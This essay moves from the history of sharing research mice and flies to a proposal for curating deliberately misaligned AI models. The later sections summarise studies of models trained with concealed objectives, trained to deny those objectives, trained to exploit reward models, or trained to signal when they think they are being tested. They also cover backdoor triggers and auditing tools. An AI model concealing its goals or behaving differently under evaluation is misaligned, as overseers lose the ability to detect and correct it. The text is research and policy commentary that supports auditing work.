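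Cre-lox mice were harder to get because no public repository distributed them before 1998. Researchers relied on private exchanges, and the maker of a mouse often wanted to be a co-author of the recipient's paper. Making a new mouse took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patent.

Under pressure from scientists, NIH director Harold Varmus negotiated an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox in the summer of 1998 and a similar one on OncoMice a year later. Researchers at non-profit institutions could use the mice under a simple institution-wide license and a one-page transfer agreement. They paid no royalties, and DuPont gave up its reach-through rights. The Jackson Laboratory agreed to collect, breed and distribute Cre-lox mice.

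DuPont kept its rights over commercial use. Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* quotes DuPont's David Block, who called the arrangement a model for making inventions free to academics while "retaining commercial rights that are reasonable". NIH later adopted a mouse-sharing rule for its grant applicants, and states in its guidance that "prolonged exclusive use of the mice" is not in the interests of researchers or public health (The Scientist's *The Skinny on Mouse Collaborations*).

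The biotechnology company Exelixis also treated academics and companies differently when it gave its fly strains to Bloomington and Harvard. The strains came from a set of 29,000 and represented about half of all known fly genes. The Scientist reports that academics could use them freely, but for-profit firms still had to license the technology. A company may lose little revenue this way, because many academic laboratories would do without the strains rather than pay for a license.

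### More research, by more people

The NIH agreements made Cre-lox mice and OncoMice easier to use but left the rules for other mice unchanged. Economists call this a natural experiment, because an outside event divided the mice into two groups as an experimenter might have. Murray and colleagues used it to estimate how easier access affected later research.

The team linked 2,171 kinds of mice to the papers that first described them, all published between 1987 and 1998. The agreements affected 28 Cre-lox mice and 102 OncoMice. The comparison group was 1,895 knockout mice and 146 mice with spontaneous mutations. The team then counted citations of each paper through 2006, since researchers who use a mouse usually cite the paper that introduced it.

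Most papers attract fewer citations as they age, so simply comparing citations before and after the agreements would be misleading. The team instead compared the change in citations for the affected mice with the change for the others, adjusting for each paper's popularity and age and for the calendar year. Suppose that citations to knockout papers fall from 20 a year to 16, a drop of 20 percent, while citations to Cre-lox papers fall from 15 to 14. The same percentage drop would have taken the Cre-lox figure to 12, so the estimated effect is a rise of about 17 percent.

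The 2009 draft gives these estimates, which leave out the first two years so that new projects had time to reach print:

| Citations counted | Estimated effect of the agreements |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30 percent |
| Next three years | +22 percent |
| Later years | +43 percent |
| Cre-lox mice only | +47 percent |
| OncoMice only | +27 percent |
| By senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38 percent |
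| By senior authors who had | +13 percent (not statistically significant) |

The 2008 draft used a different sample of mice and estimated a rise of 24 percent, so the overall figure depends somewhat on which mice are included. In both drafts, most of the increase came from researchers who were new to a given mouse.

Research also became more varied. Aghion's lecture slides *Économie de la science* (2016), which postdate the study's publication, report the same main estimates and add a 26 percent rise in keywords not previously linked to a given mouse. Keywords already linked to the mouse did not increase. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) shows the pattern for mice first described between 1992 and 1994. New keywords for the knockout mice kept declining after 1999, as they usually do, while those for Cre-lox mice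 and OncoMice increased.

Comparing Cre-lox mice with OncoMice may also help to separate the effects of legal and practical barriers to access. The Jackson Laboratory was already distributing OncoMice, so the 1999 agreement mainly removed a legal threat. The Cre-lox agreement removed a similar threat and also gave researchers a public supplier. It had the larger effect, as one would expect if practical access matters in addition to legal permission. But this result rests on only 28 mice, and the team also suggests that the Cre-lox agreement surprised researchers more because it came first.

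### What a causal reading assumes

These estimates measure the effect of the agreements only if citations of the affected mice would otherwise have followed the same trend as citations of the comparison mice. That is plausible for the knockout mice, which are also general-purpose research tools. The team found no statistically significant separate trend in the affected mice. When Aghion allows for one anyway, he finds a smaller immediate rise of about 15 percent, with weaker statistical support, followed by additional growth of about 5 percent a year.

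NIH probably pressed DuPont hardest over the methods that scientists most wanted. If demand for Cre-lox was about to grow anyway, some of the later increase would have happened without an agreement. Murray and colleagues see no evidence that demand for Cre-lox mice was growing faster than demand for knockouts. They also argue that few scientists foresaw the timing or scope of the agreements, so researchers are unlikely to have postponed projects to wait for them.

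Researchers may also have switched from the comparison mice to the newly available ones, which would make the effect look larger. This could not have distorted the estimate much, because by the paper's averages the comparison mice received more than twenty times as many citations in total. But the extra work on Cre-lox mice may have replaced work on something else entirely. The study therefore gives good evidence that open access led more people to use these mice in more ways, but not that biologists as a whole produced 30 percent more research.

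### Does depositing a strain increase its use?

A stock center can provide access without any dispute over patents. Comparing strains inside and outside the center is not enough to show whether it increases their use, because curators choose material they expect many people to want. Deposited strains might therefore attract more citations even if the center had no effect.

Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern, who also worked on the mouse study, addressed this problem in a 2011 paper. *A Penny for your Quotes?* (Furman and Stern, 2007), an earlier presentation of the research, starts from the point that producing knowledge does not guarantee that anyone else can use it. For the 2011 paper, they studied collections that moved into a public center some time after the papers describing their contents had appeared. When a whole collection moves at once, perhaps because its owner changes jobs, nobody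 has chosen each specimen for its promise at that time. The researchers could then compare citations of the same papers before and after the move.

Suppose that before the move, papers about the transferred material received 20 citations a year and similar papers about other material received 12. The center cannot have caused that gap, which reflects the selection of better-known material. If the first group then rises to 24 while the second stays at 12, the center's estimated contribution is four citations a year.

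Murray and colleagues describe the effect that Furman and Stern found as positive and significant. As with the mice, interpreting the effect as causal requires assuming that interest in the transferred material was not about to rise for some other reason. The result also does not show which of a center's services matters most, because depositing material makes it easier to order and, at the same time, puts it under the center's care and gets its identity checked. McCluskey and colleagues cite Furman and Stern's study to argue for supporting living collections.

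### Refused requests

The survey by Walsh and colleagues suggests that patents are a smaller obstacle to sharing than the mouse study might imply. None of the academics in its random sample had stopped a project because of someone else's patent, and only 1 percent reported a delay of more than a month. Just 5 percent regularly checked for patents on the materials and methods they used, even though a US court had made clear in 2002 that universities had no general exemption for research.

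Requests for materials caused more trouble. Nineteen percent of academics did not receive the last material they had requested. Over two years, 35 percent had a project delayed by more than a month because another academic did not supply something, and 14 percent abandoned at least one project for that reason. Among genomics researchers, 18 percent of requests were denied, compared with about 10 percent in a survey covering 1997 to 1999.

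Patents made no significant difference to whether researchers received the materials they requested. Transfer agreements did not seem to prevent sharing either, since suppliers denied 12 percent of requests when they asked for an agreement and 23 percent when they did not. A supplier who proposes an agreement has usually already decided to consider the request, so the lower denial rate doesn't mean that agreements encourage sharing.

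Of the 51 academics who had refused a request, just under half rated the effort of supplying the material as an important reason, and a similar share wanted to protect their own publications. Only 8 percent rated commercial value as an important reason. Walsh and colleagues suspect that this figure is too low, because scientists may not like to admit to a commercial motive. In their statistical analysis, researchers with business interests refused more requests. Walsh told The Scientist that the problem was "not patents per se" but competition, the wish to publish first, and commercial interests.

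One limit of the survey is that only about 40 percent of the academics responded. Nonrespondents had published slightly more papers but held about as many patents. Respondents could also have forgotten, or never noticed, projects that they ruled out early. For example, if DuPont's terms kept a biologist from ever considering a Cre-lox mouse, that biologist would not have reported an abandoned project.

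This partly explains how both studies can be right. The survey describes ordinary patents, which most academics could ignore without consequences, and it took place after the NIH agreements. DuPont's patents were unusual because the company tried to enforce them and universities worried about them. They also kept Cre-lox mice out of public repositories, so the mice were harder to get as well as legally restricted.

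Walsh and colleagues also consider whether refusals could benefit science as a whole, since a researcher who cannot get a popular strain may try something different instead of duplicating a rival's work. The survey could not test whether this happens, but the mouse study is some evidence against it, because research became more varied when access improved.

### The case for restrictions

Sharing a strain takes time and money. Before the Jackson Laboratory existed, the mouse breeder Leonell Strong faced complaints when he couldn't meet every request for his mice. He later wrote that he had "no intention of abandoning my career in cancer research" to become a supplier. In the survey, 93 percent of materials that academics received from one another came free of charge, so the supplier usually bore the cost of sharing, which might also help a competitor. A stock center that charges fees can take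 over this work from the strain's maker. Fees can therefore increase access, provided that they cover the supply of the strain and don't give the supplier a claim on the results.

A second argument is that people need a reward for making new tools. Murray and colleagues illustrate it with a model of research in two stages, such as inventing a method and then developing a product with it. Each stage costs *w* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the finished product is worth *V*. Openness lets the second researcher keep an extra amount, ψ, that would otherwise have gone to the first. But it also raises *A*, the chance that someone able to continue the work finds it. The expected return to the first researcher is:

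pA(pV − ψ − w) − w

If *p* is one half, *V* is 100 and *w* is 5, the first researcher expects 6.25 under restricted access, with *A* at one half and ψ at zero. If openness raises *A* to 1 and ψ to 20, she expects 7.5. If it raises ψ to 40 instead of 20, she expects to lose 2.5 and won't begin. In the model, openness can either encourage or discourage the first stage, and which it does in practice is an empirical question.

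The published version of the mouse study (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is good evidence that academics, who also gain publications and citations, will keep making mice without strong control over who uses them. It is much weaker evidence about companies that invest in new methods, because DuPont had already developed Cre-lox when it agreed to share it.

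Some terms that academics dislike can be reasonable. Walsh and colleagues point out that a short delay before publication can give a supplier time to apply for a patent on its own material. A company may also want the right to use any improvement to its material, so that nobody can block it from using its own technology. A claim to own everything the recipient discovers is harder to defend, as is a right to suppress unfavorable results, such as evidence that a drug is harmful.

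Providers may also restrict a material because it is dangerous. The 1995 uniform agreement bars recipients from using material in human subjects, or passing it on to others, without the provider's consent. A contract cannot physically stop anyone from breeding a mouse or culturing a bacterium, but it gives the provider a record of who received the material and makes someone responsible for it. Providers can keep this kind of control without royalties or reach-through rights. Under the NIH agreements, DuPont gave up both for academic research, but recipients still had to sign for the mice.

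## Which of these institutions AI misalignment research would need

Several research groups have released deliberately misaligned AI models for download. These models don't need the upkeep that living strains do, but users still need to know what they have downloaded and how it differs from other groups' models.

### The models now available

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave much more broadly. Turner and colleagues made a set of such models in 2025. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, made from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B (8B and 7B are the sizes in billions of weights). They were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested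 models trained on the same three topics with 168 questions on other subjects, asked eight times each, and judged 26.8 percent of the medical model's answers misaligned, 34.5 percent of the finance model's and 27.3 percent of the sports model's.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes another public model with a concealed objective. The model replicates one that researchers trained in 2025 to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Four teams investigated that original model without knowing its objective. To make the public version, the group first trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on invented documents about some fifty supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. Next they trained it on pairs of answers to favor the one that exploited more flaws.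 Finally they trained it not to admit its objective when questioned. The model also learned to exploit five flaws that they had left out of the second stage, so it had apparently acquired a general objective. The group released the training data along with the model.

The third set, AuditBench, is a benchmark for methods of finding hidden behaviors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to each show one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned from sample conversations that showed the behavior, and others from invented documents that described it. The team then trained each model not to admit the behavior, using one of two methods. One had the model imitate answers that didn't reveal the behavior, and the other, called KTO, also used examples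 of answers to avoid. With two methods at each stage, there are four models for each behavior, or 56 in total. The team also released versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B.

More sets followed in 2026. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and 96 more that learned a quirk by imitating another model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical choices, such as lower doses for Asian patients. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add § to its answer whenever it treats a prompt as a test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five adapters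 for Qwen3-8B, each producing one kind of misbehavior when the model's standing instructions suggest little oversight.

These groups generally report the base model, the training method and how often the model shows the intended behavior, but they report side effects much less consistently. Of the eleven earlier works Wang and colleagues looked at, all had measured the intended behavior, four had fully reported tests of general knowledge, and none had fully reported how well the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

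### How weights differ from living strains

| Task | Living strain | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping it | Feed it, or freeze and revive it | Store the file and a backup |
| Preventing change | Restart from old frozen samples | Keep the file intact |
| Checking identity | Test its DNA or breed it | Compare file hashes |
| Checking traits | Observe it under standard conditions | Run fixed prompts with fixed settings |
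| Providing a control | Backcross for several generations | Use the base model, or train a matched one |
| Replacing a loss | Get a relative from another collection | Get an exact copy from anyone who has one |

A file hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single weight in a model's file changes the code, so two researchers whose hashes match can be practically certain they have the same file. No routine test confirms the identity of a fly or mouse as completely. Someone can still train a model further and pass it on under the old name, but comparing hashes would reveal the change.

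Storing the models takes little disk space. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes, so full copies of the 56 main AuditBench models take about 7.8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Adapters take much less. For an 8,192 by 8,192 grid of weights, which has 67 million numbers, an adapter of the kind used for AuditBench stores two thin grids with about 1 million numbers in total (64 × (8,192 + 8,192)), or 1.6 percent as many. At that ratio, two adapters for each of the 56 models take about 250 gigabytes, plus 140 gigabytes for one copy of the base model.

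Running the models costs far more than storing them. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of auditing tools by having an AI agent investigate each of the 56 models 16 times with each set. The agent wrote about 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, in each of the 11,648 investigations.

A laboratory also can't tell from a matching hash whether a model will behave as its label describes, because behavior depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Donnelly and colleagues gave their model a set of harmful requests called HarmBench. Without a standing instruction, it added the § sign to none of its answers. It added the sign to 5 percent when the instruction identified it as the fictional model from its training documents, and to 94.3 percent when the instruction also described the conversation as an evaluation. On a general-knowledge test, the rate was above 90 percent under all three conditions.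 A laboratory that tested the model only on harmful requests, without the instruction, could conclude that it had downloaded the wrong model.

Numerical precision and software can also affect results. Users often round a model's weights to fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller computer. The downloaded file still has the right hash, but the computer uses slightly different numbers, and only a test can show whether the behavior remains. The test code may not run. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 31 AI safety benchmarks in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* and found that only 39 percent of the code repositories ran without modification. Some did not specify which version of a software library they needed, so users may fix the code in different ways and get different results.

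### Which institutions matter most

Misalignment research most needs a curated record of how people made each model and what it does. Standard behavioral tests come next, followed by permanent identifiers, then a few agreed base models with matched controls. Systematic coverage can wait, and a distribution center is the least urgent.

**A curated record.** The AuditBench results show why the record matters most. Two groups of models had the same base model and the same 14 hidden behaviors but were trained differently. The investigating agent made up to ten guesses about each model's hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. On average across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on models trained on documents and then by imitation, and in 22.2 percent of attempts on models trained on conversations and then with KTO.

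Suppose one laboratory tries a new tool on the first group and finds the behavior in half of its attempts, while another tries an older tool on the second group and finds it in a fifth. The difference in training could account for the whole gap, so these results don't show that the new tool is better. Concluding that it is would be the same kind of mistake that researchers made when they compared knockout mice with controls from the wrong C57BL/6 substrain.

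The training method can determine whether a tool helps or hurts. Tools that read a model's internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained with documents and imitation, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on KTO-trained models.

These differences could partly reflect how strongly each model shows its behavior, since AuditBench did not hold that constant. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, and the quirks were still much easier to find in some versions than in others. How easy they were to find depended on the training method, the base model and how the team had generated the training data. Shuffling the data had very little effect, although the team checked this for only one quirk. A record should therefore include the training method, the actual training data,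 the exact base model and the measured strength of the behavior.

It should also include the side effects of training. Wang and colleagues tested 80 released models that made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. The models scored 85.7 percent as high as the base model on conversational ability, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. When the team retrained them by a different method, one tool for reading internal activity improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage from training can affect how well an auditing tool appears to work.

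Someone has to keep the record current, because information scattered across papers is easy to miss. The table by Wang and colleagues lists AuditBench as measuring only the intended behavior, but an appendix to the AuditBench paper reports checks for unintended behaviors and for loss of the ability to follow instructions. The appendix may have been added later, but either way, a reader who relied on the table would not know about the checks.

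The hash identifies a model, so researchers would only need to confirm its behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes fixed sets of prompts that could do this. One set is the eight questions researchers first used to define emergent misalignment, and another tests whether a model can still perform the narrow task it was trained on.

A useful test needs enough answers to distinguish a real difference from chance. If a model's true rate of misaligned answers is 27 percent and its answers are independent, 100 answers give a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, and 1,344 answers give about 1.2. Repeated answers to one question tend to be similar, so the true error is larger than these figures. A user who gets 35 percent from 100 answers could be seeing chance or a real difference in her setup. She also needs to know which AI model judged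 the answers, since a different judge may count different answers as misaligned. If the judge is a commercial model that its developer later withdraws, nobody can repeat the original test exactly.

Misalignment research would need identifiers and version numbers for its models, because a name such as "CakeBake" covers many different ones. Szablewski and colleagues used it for all their models with false beliefs about baking, which they trained from two base models by seven methods. Minder and colleagues used nearly the same name for their own models. The worm geneticists' solution would work here. Each laboratory would have a code and number its own models. Any change to the weights would get a new number, and the model's record would list the file's hash.

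Descriptive names are less reliable, because they can describe the model researchers intended better than the one they got. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers trained one model to serve the user, one to serve the grader of its answers and one to serve the developer's leadership. The "user" model still answered that it was serving the grader on 5 percent of questions and the leadership on 7 percent.

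**Base models and controls.** When Szablewski and colleagues repeated their work on a second base model, the ranking of training methods by how hard they made quirks to find sometimes changed. A single reference model would make results easier to compare but would hide this variation, as the worm strain N2 does. Agreeing on three or four base models of different sizes and from different developers would be a reasonable compromise.

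The unaltered base model is also an imperfect control, because any further training can change a model in ways unrelated to the defect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* provides a better control by pairing each of its five misaligned adapters with a second adapter, trained on the same prompts but with good answers. These pairs are the closest equivalent to white-eyed and red-eyed sibling flies, and each takes one extra training run instead of ten generations of breeding.

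**Systematic coverage.** The makers of the Keio collection could try to delete every gene because they had a list of the genes. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a model can be misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) divides emergent misalignment into separate behaviors, such as abusive language and opposition to human oversight, but other researchers could reasonably divide it differently. Training methods are easier to list, so researchers can cover them systematically. AuditBench already combines each of its behaviors with every pair of methods.

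Researchers already share models fairly well without a **distribution center**. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used ten misaligned or otherwise altered models, several of them from other groups, to test a method for comparing models. Many researchers publish their files on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and a download link there does most of what Bloomington's shipping department does. A center could still check new models and preserve files that their makers delete, and someone would need to control access to models too dangerous to publish.

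### The argument for doing this together

The case for shared institutions rests on four premises:

1. Researchers want conclusions that hold across many models, most of which other people have made.
2. Results depend on features of a model besides its named defect.
3. Users cannot reliably discover those features from the model itself.
4. Separate laboratories will not consistently record the features and check the models without some common arrangement.

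If all four are true, researchers will keep misreading one another's results unless they share records and tests.

The first premise follows from the 2023 proposal's plan to compare many such models. AuditBench and the work of Szablewski and colleagues strongly support the second. The third is true of most features, though a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal the subject of its training data.

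The fourth premise is the weakest. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. He coded this pilot sample alone, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent, given the statistical uncertainty. The broken benchmark code also suggests that voluntary documentation falls short. But the groups behind the main sets released their data or code without any institution requiring it. A checklist enforced by conferences might be enough for new models, although it would not keep old records correct or rerun tests when software changes. The argument therefore supports a modest shared record and set of tests much better than a large organization.

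### Artificial defects and traces of training

Shared models with unrealistic defects could mislead everyone in the same way. Minder and colleagues ran 33 narrowly trained models and their base models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text, then averaged the differences in internal activity between each model and its base over the first few tokens. When they translated these differences into words, they often got the subject of the training data, such as stocks or baking, even though it was unrelated to the passages. An AI agent with this information and five chances to question the models identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only question the models succeeded for 39 percent, even with 50 chances.

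The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace. An auditing tool could therefore do well on these artificial models by detecting narrow training, but fail on a model that became misaligned during ordinary development.

*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) adds that narrow training may produce fragile behavior and leaves the rest of a model's behavior unconstrained. It also gives three reasons not to dismiss experiments that use narrow training. Companies let customers train models narrowly, so results can apply directly to those products. A future scheming model might share some of the peculiarities of narrowly trained models. And if researchers understand the mechanism behind a result well enough, they can predict whether it will hold under other kinds of training.

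Not every artificial model has obvious traces. Wang and colleagues found almost none in their medical models. Szablewski and colleagues found that models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model were much harder to interpret. An AI trained to describe internal activity led to the right quirk 16.3 percent of the time in these models, compared with 41.1 percent in models trained directly. A collection should therefore contain models made in several ways, so that users can check whether a tool works only on the easy ones. As with N2, researchers can allow for a peculiarity only if the record lists which models have it.

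### Early standards and aging base models

Researchers disagree about how to remove the traces, which shows the danger of setting standards too soon. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training data. They found that even one part unrelated text to ten parts training data greatly reduced the traces, though some models then learned the intended false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts and made eight comparisons with the AI that describes internal activity. Mixing made the quirk harder to find in two comparisons, made it easier to find in two and made little difference in four. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat data made a model's written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, and they advised against it unless there is another reason to do it.

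A 2025 rule requiring researchers to mix in other data would thus have been in doubt within a year. Requiring them to report whether they had done so, and how much other data they used, would have helped to settle the question. For now, the field can standardize what researchers record and leave open the best way to build a model.

Base models also become outdated much faster than strains. Worm geneticists have used N2 since the 1960s, but AuditBench depends on a model from 2024, and Donnelly and colleagues have already moved to a newer one. This weakens the argument that results become more valuable as they accumulate on one background, and it is a good reason not to put a lot of resources into covering every behavior in a single base model. When researchers change base models, they could train a few of the same defects into both the old and new models to learn which earlier findings still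 apply.

### Why recipes are not enough

A collection of finished models may still be needed even if anyone can retrain a model from published instructions, because the retrained model can behave differently from the original, as the open replication of the concealed-objective model did. The original revealed information about its objective in 1.2 percent of samples when asked to write the user's next message, and in 11.4 percent when asked to continue a third-person text about the assistant. The replication almost never revealed such information under either method. It used a different training method in one stage and changed some other details, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered.

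A recipe may also fail on a new base model. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) reports that training on insecure code, the original recipe for emergent misalignment, had only a weak effect on Qwen3-4B, so the researchers switched to a larger model. Even with the same base model and quirk, generating the training data in a new way gave Szablewski and colleagues models that were harder to interpret.

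Recipes are still worth keeping, because researchers need them to put an old defect into a new base model. But a remade model is related to the original, not identical to it, much like a stock rebuilt from other flies. When the remade model resists methods that worked on the original, researchers need both sets of weights to find out why.

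## Who could keep a shared collection of misaligned models

Researchers can compare a remade model with the original only if somebody has kept the original, along with its recipe and test results. The researchers who made it may keep all of these for a few years, but people change jobs and delete old files. A collection that outlasts them needs a custodian, an organization responsible for keeping it usable.

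### What a custodian needs

The collections described so far suggest seven requirements, each of which has at least one clear case behind it.

| Requirement | Biological case |
|---|---|
| Closeness to active research | Reviewers thought the Mid-America fly center had too few fly laboratories nearby to know what researchers wanted |
| Independence from interested parties | DuPont's patents let it set the terms for sharing mice that other laboratories had made |
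| Lasting money | One grant supplied about 90 percent of FlyBase's funding, and the US government canceled it |
| Paid curators | US mouse repositories relied heavily on donors' descriptions, and about half of the samples in a 2026 survey did not fully match their strain's name |
| Authority to remove specimens | Bloomington discards little-used stocks even when some donors object |
| A second copy elsewhere | The Yale *E. coli* center had a backup of 9,700 strains in Colorado when its building caught fire |
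| A plan for handover | Nine months after the Yale center closed, its successor was still moving the database |

The evidence is strongest that a custodian needs lasting funding, because Mid-America and Umeå closed when their money ran out and FlyBase lost experienced staff. The case for removing specimens applies least well to models. Bloomington discards flies largely because keeping them alive takes work, but model files don't need that work. An old paper may also depend on a model that nobody has downloaded for years. A custodian should therefore rarely delete anything, but it still needs the authority to label a model as faulty against its maker's wishes, or to withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

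Copying the files to a second site is easy, but the second site also needs permission to share them. If it held a backup of misaligned models on the Colorado laboratory's terms, which return strains only to their depositors, the models would survive the custodian's closure but other researchers couldn't use them. The custodian could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the second site may distribute the files if the first one stops.

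Curators who are close to the research may be less independent. Many of the people who know most about misaligned models work for companies that sell AI, and researchers will use the collection to develop tests for those companies' products. These experts could advise on which models to collect, and curators who don't work for any AI developer could make the decisions.

Curators will probably cost more than storage. A curator who spent two days on each new model, checking its record and running standard tests, could handle about 110 a year. The 56 main AuditBench models and the 157 that Szablewski and colleagues trained would take her nearly two years, although models made by the same recipe could share much of their documentation.

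### Hugging Face and Nvidia

Hugging Face already stores most of the public misaligned models described above, among more than 3 million others. Anyone can upload a model. According to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA, Hugging Face a lancé un redoutable*, the company scans every public model for malicious software and leaked data. These scans do not test whether a model's behavior matches its description. A deceptive model can pass them because its defect is in its weights, not in a hidden program. Uploaders write the descriptions, decide whether users must ask for access, and can delete their models at any time.

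In September 2026, Hugging Face agreed to let Nvidia buy the whole company for $12.93 billion. It had previously protected its independence by avoiding a dominant owner. Nvidia's smaller rivals AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all backed Hugging Face's latest funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025 Hugging Face turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor, according to Nolan's *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* (2026).

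In Nvidia's announcement that it would buy Hugging Face, chief executive Jensen Huang promised that the platform would stay open to the whole AI field, accept models from every builder, support rival chips and cloud services, and not require users to have Nvidia hardware. Nvidia repeated the commitments to openness and rival chips in a filing with the US securities regulator, according to secwatch.observer's automated summary, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). But the promise not to require Nvidia hardware appears to rest on Huang's word alone, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a web page that tracks these pledges. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told CNBC that he wanted an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team" (Taha, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, 2026).

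Critics doubt that Hugging Face can stay neutral. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* raises the possibility that Nvidia will steer developers toward its own products. It also quotes the analyst Naveen Chhabra, who expects Nvidia to see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the press does. Calvin Bridges had a similar advantage because he supplied most of the flies and so heard about everyone's experiments.

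For misaligned models, the conflict of interest is less direct than for chips. Nvidia has published more than 500 of its own models on the platform, so it would be hosting other people's deliberately harmful versions of its products. It has also invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models researchers want to test. Neither fact means Nvidia would interfere, but the pledges do not address these conflicts. They also include no promise to keep any particular model available.

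Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face was not yet complete in early December 2026. In October, the US Department of Justice was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing. Huang left his post on November 12 and returned on December 1. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still aimed to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved it.

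Huang's absence showed how much the pledges depend on who runs Nvidia. Researchers can protect themselves more reliably by keeping a second copy of the public models with another host, preferably in another country. Nvidia warns investors that governments could restrict open models, which could affect the platform. Hugging Face has taken a similar precaution with Safetensors, its standard file format for models. It gave the format to the PyTorch Foundation, a software organization, so that its future would no longer depend on one company.

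### Meridian Labs and Petri

Anthropic made a similar transfer in May 2026, giving its auditing tool Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. In Petri, one AI model puts another through simulated situations, and a third scores the transcripts for misaligned behavior. Anthropic had used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic said the transfer would keep Petri independent of any AI laboratory, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral.

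Meridian also hosts Inspect, a program for running tests on AI models, and Scout, which helps researchers analyze the transcripts (IT Brief New Zealand). This makes it a natural candidate to maintain standard behavioral tests, the second most urgent need, after a curated record. It is much less clear whether Meridian could also keep models, because its known projects are software tools and Anthropic did not mention storing weights in its announcement.

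The announcement does not identify Meridian's funders either, and no public accounts seem to show who they are. Meridian's funding affects its independence as well as its survival. If Meridian depended on Anthropic's money, Petri would be less neutral than its change of owner makes it appear. Meridian should publish who pays for its work, and for how long, before anyone entrusts a collection to it.

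Inspect Evals, a related project that maintains a shared set of tests that run on Inspect, shows how precarious this kind of funding can be. In *inspect evals*, a funding appeal on Manifund, its organizers expected £53,000 for three months from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The sum had to cover 20 percent sales tax. If that figure includes the tax, about £44,000 is left, or less than £15,000 a month. Short contracts like this can pay for fixing software but make it difficult to promise a curator a job.

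### Companies, governments and universities

AI developers have the most expertise and probably the most interesting specimens. The original concealed-objective model stayed private, so outsiders had to build the replication and could not compare the two sets of weights. But Anthropic's reason for giving away Petri also applies to a collection. A developer that chose the specimens could fill the collection with defects its own tools detect well, even unintentionally, because its staff would naturally contribute the models they had studied. Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, so it now has a duty to outside shareholders. Developers would be better suited to donating models and money than to keeping the collection.

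The UK AI Security Institute does not sell AI, and it is close to the research. Anthropic reports that Petri became a major part of how the institute tests whether models tend to sabotage AI research. The institute could plausibly hold models too dangerous to publish. However, the government can change its priorities, and as a security body it might be reluctant to serve foreign researchers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already distributed deliberately compromised models for TrojAI, a program in which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, paid teams to detect hidden triggers. A model with such a trigger behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. One public set from 2020 contained 1,000 models that classified pictures of invented traffic signs. Half had a trigger, and the rest served as controls.

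NIST also kept some models private. Teams sent in their detection software and NIST ran it on these models, which tested the software fairly without releasing the weights. TrojAI was a temporary research program, and a hidden trigger is a narrower defect than most kinds of misalignment. But NIST has long sold reference materials, which are samples with certified properties that laboratories use to check their instruments. Keeping a small set of certified reference models would be a fairly natural extension of that work.

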